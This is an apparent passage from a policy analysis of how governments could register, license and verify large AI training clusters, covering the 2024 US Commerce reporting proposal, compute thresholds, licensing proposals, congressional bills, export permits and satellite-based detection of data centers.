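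Notifications would be due on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October. The Bureau would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and 7 days to clarify an unclear one. A company with nothing new would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row. After that, it could stop filing until it had something to report.

The Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, and that the reports would take all new respondents a combined total of about 5,000 hours a year. Commerce estimated that providers would have spent about 246,000 hours just setting up the identification programs in the cloud proposal. A register takes far less work because very few companies have a very large cluster.

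The proposal improved on the order's definition of a cluster, which had counted only machines in a single data center connected at more than 100 gigabits per second. It dropped the single-data-center condition, so a cluster spread over several buildings, like Prometheus, could count as one. The machines had to be "transitively connected", which means that if machine A connects to B and B to C, all three belong to the same cluster even without a direct link between A and C. The proposal also raised the required connection speed to 300 gigabits per second. An owner could try to stay off the register by keeping the links between two halves of a site at or below that speed, but this would also slow any training run that used both halves.

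In other respects the proposal was weaker than the order. The order applied to anyone who possessed a large cluster, but the proposal covered the event of "coming into possession" of one. The Bureau evidently meant to include existing clusters, because its commentary said that companies that had already developed large ones would have to report. But a company that had bought its cluster years earlier and trained nothing large on it since could argue that it had no activity to report. Even a company that had filed could stop after seven quarters without reportable activity, while its cluster was still running.

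The text of the proposed rule also omitted the cluster's location and power. It required the Bureau to ask about training activities, model weights, safety tests, and other matters relevant to model safety or national security. The list was not exhaustive, so the Bureau could have asked for the location and power anyway. WSGR expected questions about a company's hardware capacity and the clusters it owned or planned to acquire. It would be better to name location and power in the text of a new register's rule, since recording them is the main reason to have a register.

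Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024) puts the penalty for failing to report at a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. Anthropic's rent at the two Colossus sites is $10,000 about every 21 seconds, so only the threat of prison would have been much of a deterrent.

### Who would have had to report

In an ordinary rental or a partner-owned cluster, the owner would have reported the cluster and the developer would have reported the training run. For example, Amazon would have registered New Carlisle, and Anthropic would have notified the Bureau of any large run there. The government could have compared the two reports. For a self-owned cluster or in-house training, both reports would have come from the same company.

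The proposal would probably have covered financing arrangements that are hard to classify under customer-identification rules. In Anthropic's TPU deal, a finance company acquires the chips, and Anthropic arguably comes into possession of the cluster when it takes the lease. Both companies might have reported the cluster to the Bureau, but a duplicate entry does less harm than a missing one. However, the proposal did not define possession, so a developer that rents a whole site, as Anthropic does at Colossus 1, might have assumed that only the owner had to report it.

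The duty would have applied to American citizens and permanent residents, to companies organised under American law, including their foreign branches, and to any individual in the United States. It would have covered a Chinese company's American subsidiary that bought chips and trained models on them in Ohio, which the cloud proposal would have missed. It would not clearly have covered a cluster in Malaysia owned by an American company's Malaysian subsidiary, because a subsidiary is a separate foreign company, not a branch. To apply the duty in that case, the Bureau would have had to show that the American parent was itself developing or acquiring the cluster.

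Epoch AI can already name the owners of the largest American sites. A register would add the actual number of chips, how the owner has networked them, and notice of a new cluster before it opens. It could also reveal owners who are now among Epoch AI's unnamed "others", if their clusters were large enough.

### The Defense Production Act

Section 4.2(a) could reach American companies because it relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president act to make sure that American industry can supply the national defense. The cloud rules, by contrast, relied on emergency powers over dealings with foreigners. Under the Defense Production Act, the president may require reports and records from any person, inspect premises and take sworn testimony, including to study what the country's industry can do. An earlier executive order had delegated these powers to Commerce.

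The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore had to justify the register as a study of the defense industry. It argued that makers of aircraft, missile launchers and signals equipment already use AI and will need the most capable models to stay competitive, so the government should know how many American companies are building such models, or have the hardware to build them, and whether it needs to encourage more. It also argued that an unreliable model could cause accidents in military use, and that an enemy could steal or misuse a powerful one. When it announced the proposal, the Bureau called the information vital for ensuring that the technology is safe, reliable and able to withstand cyberattacks.

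This is a reasonable basis for collecting information about clusters. It would be less suitable for a register meant to prepare for a halt, because the act exists to secure production and a halt would stop production.

The act also forbids the government from publishing the answers unless the president decides that withholding them would be contrary to the national defense, so the register would have been for officials only. Congress has to renew most of the act every few years, and a register based on the act would last only as long as Congress kept renewing it.

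President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 and 77 other orders and memoranda on 20 January 2025, according to the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The revoking order also required two White House officials to review everything the government had done under those orders and to rescind, replace or amend it as appropriate. Three days later, the president signed Executive Order 14179, which required another, immediate review of actions taken under Executive Order 14110, according to its text in the Federal Register (2025). Officials were to suspend or revise any policies that conflicted with the new order if necessary, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on Removing Barriers To American Leadership In Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

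Commerce does not appear to have finalised or formally withdrawn the September 2024 proposal. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) lists it as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from that November, and it was still on Commerce's regulatory agenda in spring 2025. The revocation removed the instruction to collect the reports, but not the Defense Production Act or the order that delegated the act's powers. A later president could therefore ask for the same reports without a new statute, if the act were still in force.

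### How large the threshold is

A speed of 10^20 operations per second sounds exact, but the proposal did not say how precise the operations had to be. A chip can calculate with longer or shorter numbers, and it is faster with shorter ones. The H100 is about half as fast with 16-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones, so the threshold has two possible meanings:

10^20 ÷ (1,979 × 10^12) ≈ 50,500 H100s at 8-bit precision

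10^20 ÷ (989.5 × 10^12) ≈ 101,000 H100s at 16-bit precision

An owner with 81,000 H100s, about the computing power of Huawei's Horinger campus, would be above the threshold on only one of the two readings. The proposal did settle a related question by excluding sparsity, a technique that lets a chip skip some of the zeros in a calculation and can double its advertised speed.

Total processing performance avoids the problem because it already accounts for bit length. In these units, the 2024 threshold is 0.8 billion at 8-bit precision or 1.6 billion at 16-bit, which is 67 or 133 times the 12 million in the November 2026 remote-access rule.

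The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, accepted the order's threshold in its *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024), but suggested in a footnote that 10^19 might be more appropriate. It reasoned that a cluster of that speed could perform 10^26 operations in about three months. The table compares the three thresholds.

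| Threshold | H100s needed | Time to perform 10^26 operations at 40 percent of top speed |
|---|---|---|
| 12,000,000 TPP, in the 2026 remote-access rule | 758 | More than 5 years (at 8-bit precision) |
| 10^19 operations per second, suggested by the Future of Life Institute | 5,050 (8-bit) or 10,100 (16-bit) | 289 days |
| 10^20 operations per second, in the 2024 proposal | 50,500 (8-bit) or 101,000 (16-bit) | 29 days |

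The institute's estimate assumes that the chips run at nearly full speed. At a more realistic 40 percent of full speed, the run would take 289 days. Epoch AI thinks that training runs stop being economic after about nine months, so a register with a threshold of 10^19 would include nearly every cluster where a run of 10^26 operations makes commercial sense. This is a better argument for the lower threshold than the institute's.

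The remote-access threshold of 758 H100s would be much too low for a register of this kind, because the register would include many clusters too small for frontier training.

The 2024 threshold has the opposite problem. The register would have excluded a cluster of about 15,000 H100s, which can perform 10^26 operations in 100 days at 40 percent of top speed. The developer would still have had to report the training run, but if it had not, the Bureau would have had no record of the hardware that might have raised suspicion.

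In September 2024 the Bureau wrote that its threshold for training runs exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". Grok 4's training has since used about five times the threshold amount. The Bureau expected to update both this threshold and the one for clusters as the technology advanced, partly to keep the number of companies that must report small. Raising the training-run threshold makes sense if the aim is to monitor only frontier models. Raising the cluster threshold would be riskier, because it would remove clusters from the register that could still train models as large as those the government was worried about in 2024.

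### Reports that arrive after the run

A cluster exactly at the 2024 threshold could finish a reportable training run in about a month at 40 percent of its top speed:

10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^20) = 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days

The notification dates are about 91 days apart, so a whole run fits between two of them. The duty to report plans six months ahead would have reduced this problem. A company that by 15 April had planned to carry out a run by 15 October would have had to include it in its April notification. The Bureau would have learned too late only about runs that a company planned and finished between two notification dates.

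Suppose a developer decides on 20 April to train a model, starts on 1 May and finishes on 30 May. It must notify the Bureau by 15 July, more than six weeks after the run ends. If the Bureau sends its questions the same day, the answers are due in mid-August.

In 2024, a company was unlikely to schedule a run of 10^26 operations on a few days' notice, because the run would have occupied one of the largest clusters in the world for weeks. Such late scheduling is easier to imagine now, because a tenth of Colossus 2 can do the same work in about ten days.

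The notification dates matter for bigger runs too. SpaceX's hypothetical run of 10^27 operations at Colossus 2 would start on 1 February 2027 and end around 11 May. If SpaceX had planned the run by 15 January, the Bureau would know about it 17 days before it began. If SpaceX settled on the plan a few days later, its next notification would be due on 15 April, when the run would be about three quarters complete. Its answers to the Bureau's first questions would be due in mid-May, a few days after training ended.

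Some commenters wanted faster reports. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group, warned in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* that a quarterly schedule might miss rapid breakthroughs, and asked the Bureau to request extra reports between the fixed dates. It also wanted a way for employees and third parties to report voluntarily, and clear criteria for passing safety information to other bodies. The Future of Life Institute asked for a confidential reporting channel for workers, and wanted companies to report unforeseen capabilities within a week of discovering them.

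These changes would help most after a run had produced something surprising. To learn of every run before it starts, the government would have to tie the deadline to the run, for example by setting it a fixed number of days before training begins. The EU AI Act comes closer, because its two-week deadline starts when the developer knows that its model will cross the threshold. Quarterly deadlines work well enough for the hardware, because a large cluster takes many months to build and then stays where it is.

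### Registers of chips

The Future of Life Institute also wanted the Bureau to create a registry of large clusters of advanced chips in the United States, with an entry for each chip. Data centers would report which chips they had, how many, and their total computing power, and would update this information after a large purchase. Developers would report which hardware they used for each large training run. Chip makers would report large sales and identify the buyers, and the institute wanted reports on resales as well. Cloud companies would have to check the identity of domestic customers who used a lot of compute.

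When a company owns its cluster, the chip maker's report is the most useful of these. Only SpaceX knows what it is training, but Nvidia has its own sales records. If SpaceX registered 500,000 chips and Nvidia had sold it a million, the Bureau would know to ask about the difference. Nvidia often sells through server manufacturers, however, so the registry would have to track the chips through more than one sale.

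The check is weaker for Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips because the companies that own them also designed them. Google's own records can't independently confirm how many TPUs it has, so the government would have to get those numbers from the companies that manufacture the chips or help supply them, such as Broadcom.

Chips are also resold, and the Future of Life Institute expected the biggest AI companies to sell theirs when better ones came out. If Meta sold its 129,000 H100s in lots of 10,000, no buyer would acquire a cluster large enough to report under the 2024 threshold. A registry of individual chips could track each lot if sellers reported their sales. But it would be much larger than a register of clusters, since Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s at the end of 2025. It also would not show whether the chips were networked together, so it would supplement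 reports on clusters rather than replace them.

### Objections to compute thresholds

In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Omaar objected that compute thresholds may miss high-performing models and could burden open-source projects. The Future of Life Institute supported the proposal, but it gave some evidence for the first objection when it wrote that models were becoming more capable while needing less compute. If that continues, a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations will miss models as capable as those it used to catch.

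This is a serious problem for reports on training runs and a smaller one for reports on clusters. A cluster that can train an inefficient model can also train an efficient one, and registering the hardware doesn't require anyone to judge the model. But a register would not help with a capable model trained on a few thousand chips unless the threshold were much lower.

The worry about open-source projects is weaker. A project would have had nothing to report until it performed 10^26 operations or acquired a cluster the size of 50,000 H100s, and the Bureau thought at most 15 companies had reached either point. Meta, which has published the weights of many of its models, can manage to answer questions every quarter.

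The 2023 order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, and the Bureau planned to cover them in a separate survey. A hundred H100s at 40 percent of top speed would reach that threshold in about 15 days. A university laboratory could do this, but it would have much less staff time than Meta for the paperwork.

The reports would have been cheap to produce, but companies may also have disliked the proposal because it could lead to further licensing controls. Mayer Brown expected the government to use the reported information in deciding whether to impose them. A company that thought this likely might have preferred not to disclose its clusters.

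### Later proposals and electricity

Since 2025, American officials have paid more attention to large clusters abroad than at home. In early 2026 the Commerce Department drafted an export rule that set licensing tiers by how much computing capacity the buyer planned to install, according to Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. Shipments of up to 1,000 Nvidia GB300 chips were at the low end. The draft soon disappeared from the government's regulatory tracking system without explanation. Even if adopted, it would have given officials no information about clusters in the United States.

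The nearest thing to a domestic register in Congress is an environmental bill, the Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act. Representatives Don Beyer and Nanette Barragán introduced it in June 2026, and Senator Ed Markey introduced a Senate version the next day. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026), the House version would apply to any facility, or connected group of facilities, that has AI infrastructure and a peak load or rated capacity above 50 megawatts. The operator would report its environmental impacts to the Environmental Protection Agency every year, and the agency would publish everything except confidential commercial information.

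The bill covers companies that train on their own machines as well as those that rent them out, so Meta and SpaceX would report along with Amazon and Oracle. Its 50-megawatt size limit is close to the 2024 proposal's limit of 10^20 operations per second. At about 1,000 H100 equivalents per megawatt, Epoch AI's figure for Google's existing TPUs, 50 megawatts supports the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s, which can perform about 10^20 operations per second at 8-bit precision. As chips become more energy-efficient, the two limits will diverge because more computing power will fit under 50 megawatts.

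A yearly report would also be much slower than the Bureau's quarterly notifications. A cluster at the 2024 threshold could complete twelve runs of 10^26 operations in the year that one report covers. If the operator did not file, the agency would first ask it to do so, and could impose a penalty only once the report was six months late. The bill does not set the amount of the penalty and provides no extra money to administer the scheme. A 2024 version made reporting voluntary. The mandatory version may get a hearing now that Democrats are about to control the House, where Barragán sits on one of the committees responsible for it.

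The European Union already has a register based on electricity. Under its Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023, operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment report every year to a European database on measures such as energy consumption, water use, waste heat and the share of renewable energy. The threshold is a hundredth of the one in the American bill, so the database covers many data centers with no AI chips. Operators do not have to report which models anyone trained.

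Either system could give officials a starting list of large sites and their operators. But officials could not tell training from other work by a site's annual electricity use, because chips that answer users' questions draw power too. An annual report of Colossus 1's electricity use might have looked much the same before and after SpaceX rented the site to Anthropic.

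## How would licensing of AI data centers work?

Facility licensing would make it illegal to run a large AI data center without a government permit. Under a register, Meta could build its Prometheus cluster, start training and tell the government about it. A licensing law would require Meta to get approval first, and Meta could lose the permit if it stopped meeting the conditions. American data centers already need local permits for things like construction and air pollution, but they do not need one to train AI models.

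Like a register, a license applies to the hardware, so it covers owners who train their own models as well as those who rent to others. A government that learned of a worrying training run from a register would still need a legal power to stop it. Licensing requires the company to show that it meets the conditions, and makes it an offence to run an unlicensed site whether or not the training there is dangerous.

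### The main proposals

Microsoft's *Governing AI*, a policy paper from May 2023, supported licensing both the most capable models and the data centers behind them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked Congress to license models the week before. Microsoft argued that a regulator could enforce model licensing effectively only if it also licensed the data centers.

A year later, Heim and colleagues suggested that governments might license compute providers, as they license operators of critical infrastructure in other industries. They discuss the idea only briefly, as one way to make sure providers follow the rules themselves while monitoring their customers.

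The most detailed text is a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose researchers think that AI much smarter than humans could cause human extinction. Member countries, led by the United States and China, would require all but the smallest clusters to be in facilities that the countries had declared and opened to monitoring. The draft does not use the word "license" for this, but a company in a member country could not lawfully run a large cluster anywhere else.

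### Which sites need a license, and who applies

The draft agreement has by far the lowest threshold, covering any networked or co-located set of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s. That many H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and have a total processing performance of about 253,000, which is about 2% of the threshold in the remote-access rule of November 2026. Microsoft gave no figure for data centers, and Heim and colleagues had in mind only providers with enough hardware for frontier AI.

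Scher and colleagues chose a threshold of 16 H100s to match the draft agreement's limits on training. The agreement would ban most runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. At half their top speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one, so a company could do little banned training on unmonitored hardware. However, a threshold this low is hard to enforce. Scher and colleagues think data centers with more than 100,000 H100 equivalents are hard to hide and intelligence agencies could probably find those with about 10,000, but they expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be difficult to find.

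A license requirement meant only for training runs of 10^26 operations could apply to data centers with at least about 15,000 H100s, which can finish such a run in 100 days. This threshold would have to fall over time to keep covering equally capable models. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three every year. At that rate, the threshold would need to be 5,000 H100s after one year and about 1,700 after two.

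The law must also specify who applies for the license. Microsoft's proposal would license the operator of the data center, and a developer could qualify with its own infrastructure. Meta would therefore apply for Prometheus, and SpaceX for Colossus 2. The choice is harder for the TPUs that Anthropic is leasing, because the finance company that owns them is poorly placed to promise good security at the site. It would make more sense to license whoever runs the machines and forbid owners from leasing large numbers of chips to an unlicensed site.

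Heim and colleagues would license the provider rather than each site. One license could then cover all of Google's data centers, which would save paperwork. But a government would hesitate to suspend that license, because doing so would threaten all the data centers at once, including those that other businesses depend on. A separate license for each site would be easier to suspend.

Under the draft agreement, large data centers could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger monitored facility and use them remotely. A university with 50 H100s, for example, would still own them but could no longer keep them on campus.

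### Conditions of the license

To get the license Microsoft proposes, an operator would have to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security, safety architecture and possibly export-control compliance. It would then exchange information about threats with the developer and the regulator, and might have to report any use of compute that looked like a large training run. If an AI system controlled critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, the operator would also need its own way to intervene in case the system's other safeguards failed.

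Most of these conditions make sense for company-owned hardware. Meta can protect an unreleased model from theft and keep a log of its training runs, and a regulator could refuse it a license if it did neither.

Microsoft's paper is inconsistent about whether data centers used only for training would need a license. One passage proposes licensing data centers used for "testing or deployment", while others also mention development, and a chart of the proposed rules includes training. A law would have to include training explicitly, or SpaceX could argue that it needed no license for a site where it trained models but did not test or deploy them.

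Critics worry that licensing would protect established companies, and Microsoft's support for it gives them some reason to. By 2023, Microsoft already ran the kind of data center it wanted the government to license, including one in Iowa with more than 10,000 GPUs that it had built exclusively for OpenAI. A demanding permit would be harder for a new competitor to get than for Microsoft.

Whether the cost of compliance would keep competitors out depends on the licensing threshold. At the 2025 price, 15,000 H100s cost about $470 million, so spending $5 million a year on compliance would add about 1 percent to the price of the chips. For a company with 17 H100s, the same $5 million would be nearly ten times the price of the chips. Heim and colleagues expect their own scheme to have a limited effect on competition because it would apply only to large-scale AI infrastructure and to customers whose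 workloads cost tens of millions of dollars or more.

The regulator's discretion is a more serious problem than the cost. Microsoft offered to share its expertise to help governments decide which models need a license. A regulator that relied on such help could set license conditions that suit the companies providing it. Published criteria, deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal would help new applicants, although established companies would still lobby over the criteria.

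### Inspectors and trade secrets

A license can require the operator to admit inspectors at any time, even if the government does not suspect a violation. Heim and colleagues propose spot checks. Scher and colleagues want continuous monitoring on site, at first by inspectors with physical access to the chips. They point out that the United States already does something similar in other industries. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission places two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant, and meat producers cannot slaughter animals unless government inspectors are on site.

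Placing two inspectors at each of the 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks, some of which are outside the United States, would require 198 people. A government could find that many, but they would need to understand very large training systems, and AI companies compete for the same people. License fees could help pay for the inspectors; the nuclear regulator recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates. Heim and colleagues also suggest putting AI oversight in a single authority within the Commerce Department, where it could work closely with the officials who run the chip export controls.

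The shortage would be much worse under the draft agreement, because there are far more clusters above 16 H100s than frontier sites. The draft addresses this by letting the treaty's technical body order countries to move their chips into fewer facilities.

Inspections could also expose trade secrets. Under the draft, a developer planning a training run above 10^22 operations would have to give the technical body supervised access to all its training code and data. Inspectors could not remove data or storage devices from the facility, and the body would have to log access to the data and protect it against copying. These safeguards would not stop an inspector from remembering a useful training method. American companies would be especially worried because the inspectors would include Chinese officials. Scher and colleagues concede that verification could leak sensitive information.

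A purely domestic license would carry less risk because it would involve no foreign inspectors and could require less information. To enforce a limit on the size of training runs, an inspector needs to know only how many chips a run uses and for how long. Enforcing a rule about training methods, such as the draft's list of permitted techniques, requires reading the code.

### Approving large training runs

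A license to operate a site doesn't have to cover every training run there. Microsoft's proposal regulated runs mainly through a separate license for models, which would require developers to give advance notice of large runs and pass several checkpoints along the way. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could pause a run that used more compute than the developer was approved to use. But when SpaceX trains on its own chips, it would have to enforce that limit on itself, so the regulator would need another way to monitor the run.

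The draft agreement would require separate approval for each run above 10^22 operations. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility would each have to agree in writing, and either could refuse or demand changes. The draft bans runs above 10^24 operations, with exemptions for activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, so normally only fairly small runs could be approved. Grok 4's training used about 500 times as many operations as that limit allows. Colossus 2, running at 40 percent of its top speed, would pass the limit in about 14 minutes.

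Companies would object to the delay, and nuclear licensing shows how long permits can take. American nuclear plants traditionally needed separate permits for construction and operation, though a company can now apply for both together. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took almost four years, from 2008 to 2012, to approve two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. If frontier training compute kept growing fivefold a year, it would increase about 600-fold in four years, and conditions written for the original application would be badly out of date.

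An AI regulator could still usefully copy the construction permit. If the government has concerns about a new data center, everyone is better off if it raises them before the company has spent billions of dollars. The regulator could also check the security plans during construction, so the review need not delay the opening.

Decisions on individual runs would have to be much quicker. If SpaceX got everything ready for a 99-day run at Colossus 2 and then waited 30 days for approval, the project would take almost a third longer. But SpaceX could apply when it reserved the chips and use them for other work while it waited.

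The law could also let a training run begin if the regulator missed its deadline. That would protect companies from delays, but a government could then avoid enforcing the law by leaving the regulator short of staff.

### Suspending a license

A regulator can suspend a license when the operator breaks the license's conditions, before anyone is harmed. In 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. The plant did not restart until 1989. Similarly, an AI regulator could act against a data center with poor security before anyone steals a model.

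Under the draft agreement, the technical body could pause a single training run if monitoring revealed worrying capabilities. If the body could not tell whether a facility was using its chips for banned training, the owner would have to power all of them off, and inspectors would make sure they stayed off.

A national license should also allow partial suspension, because the same site may be used both to train new models and to run existing ones. A regulator could then withdraw permission for large training runs without interrupting service to users. Heim and colleagues want any power to halt training to come with a process for appeals and for correcting violations. Without that process, a developer could lose months of work to a mistaken suspension.

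The table compares the three proposals.

| Part of the license | Microsoft | Heim and colleagues | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum size | No figure for data centers | Providers of frontier-scale compute | More than 16 H100 equivalents |
| Who answers for it | Data center operator, including a developer with its own site | Compute provider | Member countries, which must make owners comply |
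| Conditions | Security, safety architecture, possibly export compliance and reports of large runs | Secure infrastructure, accurate records, enough independence from customers | Declared location, registered chips, monitored use |
| Inspection | Left open | Spot checks and investigations | Continuous, on site |
| Large training runs | Advance notice and checkpoints, under a separate model license | Limits set by the developer's approvals | Written approval above 10^22 operations; ban above 10^24 |
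| Suspension | Left open | License or chip supply could depend on compliance | Orders to pause runs or power off chips |

### Bills in Congress

An American licensing scheme would probably need a new statute. The findings of S. 5616, a Senate bill introduced in late 2024, cite testimony that the government may lack the authority to respond to extreme security risks from frontier models. Several later bills would give the government more authority, but mostly over models and developers.

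| Bill | What it regulates | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (September 2025) | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Evaluation program at the Energy Department |
| Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act (March 2026) | Facilities | Halt on building and upgrading |
| Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act (July 2026) | Providers of frontier models | Access for the National Security Agency at least 21 days in advance |
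| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Large frontier developers | Independent audits and transparency reports |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (September 2026) | Models, and the people and companies that build them | Ban on superintelligence; pause on advanced development; approval before deployment |

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. Senate by Senator Bernie Sanders, is the only bill in the table that regulates facilities. It covers any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale", as well as sites above 20 megawatts that have either liquid cooling or at least 20 kilowatts of power for a single server rack. At about 1,000 H100 equivalents per megawatt, a 20-megawatt site supports about 20,000 H100 equivalents. Connected sites count as one if the same company, or companies under common control, own or operate them. The definition therefore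 covers clusters spread over several buildings, and a company could not avoid it by dividing a site among its subsidiaries.

The bill would stop owners from building or upgrading these data centers until Congress passed further laws and expressly ended the moratorium. The Energy Department could inspect sites, issue subpoenas and make future permits depend on compliance. Existing data centers would not need a permit to keep running, so although SpaceX could not expand Colossus 2, it could keep training frontier models on the chips already there. The bill would also require quarterly public reports on topics such as energy use, wages and financing, but not on training.

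The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders introduced with Representative Greg Casar, would affect training much more, though it would not license any facilities. It would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy an AI system with certain "precursor" traits, even for internal use, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). One such trait is the capacity to automate AI research. The ban would apply to Meta and Anthropic regardless of who owned their hardware.

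The bill would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment. Sanders and Casar write in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, that the department would monitor frontier systems at every stage of their lifecycle. Individuals who broke the rules could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty". The summary doesn't mention a permit for data centers, but to catch a secret training run, the department would probably need to know which sites could carry one out. A facility license could therefore help it enforce the ban.

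Reason objects that the bill would outlaw current models, because its sponsors have said that today's AI can automate research. A facility license avoids this problem, since counting chips is easier than deciding which capabilities a model has. But it would also apply to a company that used a large cluster only for harmless models.

The Risk Evaluation Act covers AI systems based on their training compute, according to Congress Docket. The U.S. Senate text gives the Energy Secretary 360 days to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight, which could in principle include facility licensing. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) concerns the development and deployment of frontier AI and places audit and reporting duties on large developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

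King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access* describes a package from Senator Mark Warner, part of which would give the National Security Agency early access to models. The package also includes a Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act. In *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), Warner's office presents that bill as a response to the strain that data centers put on local energy, water and infrastructure, so it would regulate facilities for reasons unrelated to training.

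None of these bills has become law. Those introduced in the current Congress will expire in January 2027 if they haven't passed by then, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Casar has said that a narrower bill against AI that builds better AI would be a priority in the new Congress and might attract some Republican support.

### Data center permits under the export rules

American officials have already designed permits for AI data centers, but only for those abroad. In 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security created a "validated end user" status for foreign data centers. Suppliers could ship advanced chips to an approved data center without a separate export license for each shipment. To qualify, the operator had to describe its security and its customers and accept visits from US officials. Once approved, it had to file regular reports.

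These conditions resemble those Microsoft proposed a year earlier, but the status was optional. An operator without it could still receive chips under ordinary export licenses. If an approved operator broke the rules, the Bureau could withdraw the status and block further shipments, but chips already delivered would keep working.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 expanded the idea by creating one version of the status for companies based in the United States and close allies, and another for companies based in most other countries. An American company with the first version would have had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside the group of close allies.

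The Bureau of Industry and Security never enforced these limits. It announced in May 2025 that it would drop the Diffusion Rule, and both versions of the status should have ended with the formal repeal in November 2026. The 2024 program came from a separate rule, and the Bureau's summary of the repeal does not mention it, so it is unclear whether that program is still in effect. The remote-access rule relies instead on case-by-case licenses.

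The same could happen to any domestic license created by executive action, so a company might spend two years building a data center to meet conditions that the next administration abolishes.

The export rules are also relevant to the objection that licensing would drive AI companies abroad. Heim and colleagues think their scheme can succeed only if many countries adopt it, because developers could otherwise move to places with weaker oversight. The United States has some leverage, since most frontier developers use American chips and the government can restrict their export. In the November 2026 rule, the Bureau warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip controls. A licensing law could similarly allow chip exports only to data centers that met equivalent standards.

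If only domestic data centers needed an operating license, an American developer could avoid needing one by building in Malaysia. Current policy would make that easier, because the new license requirement for chips going to Malaysia and four other countries exempts American companies. Congress could prevent this workaround by requiring operating licenses for American companies' foreign sites as well.

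The Data Center Moratorium Act is much blunter. It would ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centers to any country without laws comparable to those the bill demands at home, including policies to prevent job losses from AI and to share the industry's wealth with the public. Few countries, if any, have such laws, so the ban would also cut off American allies.

Export controls would have little effect on Chinese developers that use Chinese chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. A license that let frontier training continue under conditions would delay American developers less than a pause would. However, a site such as Huawei's at Horinger would need a license only if China passed a similar law or joined an agreement that required one.

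## Could outsiders check what a company-owned cluster is doing?

Outsiders can usually find a data center large enough for frontier training and estimate its computing power, but they cannot reliably tell from outside whether it is training a model. A company that trains on its own hardware also controls the building, the meters and the logs, so a government that wanted to check on it would have to send inspectors, install instruments that the company cannot secretly alter, or get information from employees.

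*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats finding sites and monitoring them as separate tasks. If Meta registered Prometheus, a government would still need to know whether Meta had another large, unregistered cluster and what Prometheus was doing.

### Finding a data center

A large AI data center differs from a warehouse or factory in having cooling equipment outside or on the roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Researchers often hear of a site through news reports or company announcements and then search satellite images for it. When they knew only that Amazon was building somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they looked for freshly cleared land and matched the buildings to an Amazon site in Indiana.

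Building and pollution permits give details that images don't show. Backup generators usually burn diesel, so an operator normally needs an air quality permit, which gives the number of generators and the capacity of each. Some applications also include blueprints, the number of buildings planned and the owner's name.

Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment gives a good idea of how much computing a site can support. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of each cooling unit from its type, its size and the number of fans, then calculates the power available to the computing equipment (IT power):

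IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. To convert electrical power into computing power, Epoch AI uses the owner's known purchases and the site's opening date to work out which chips the site probably has.

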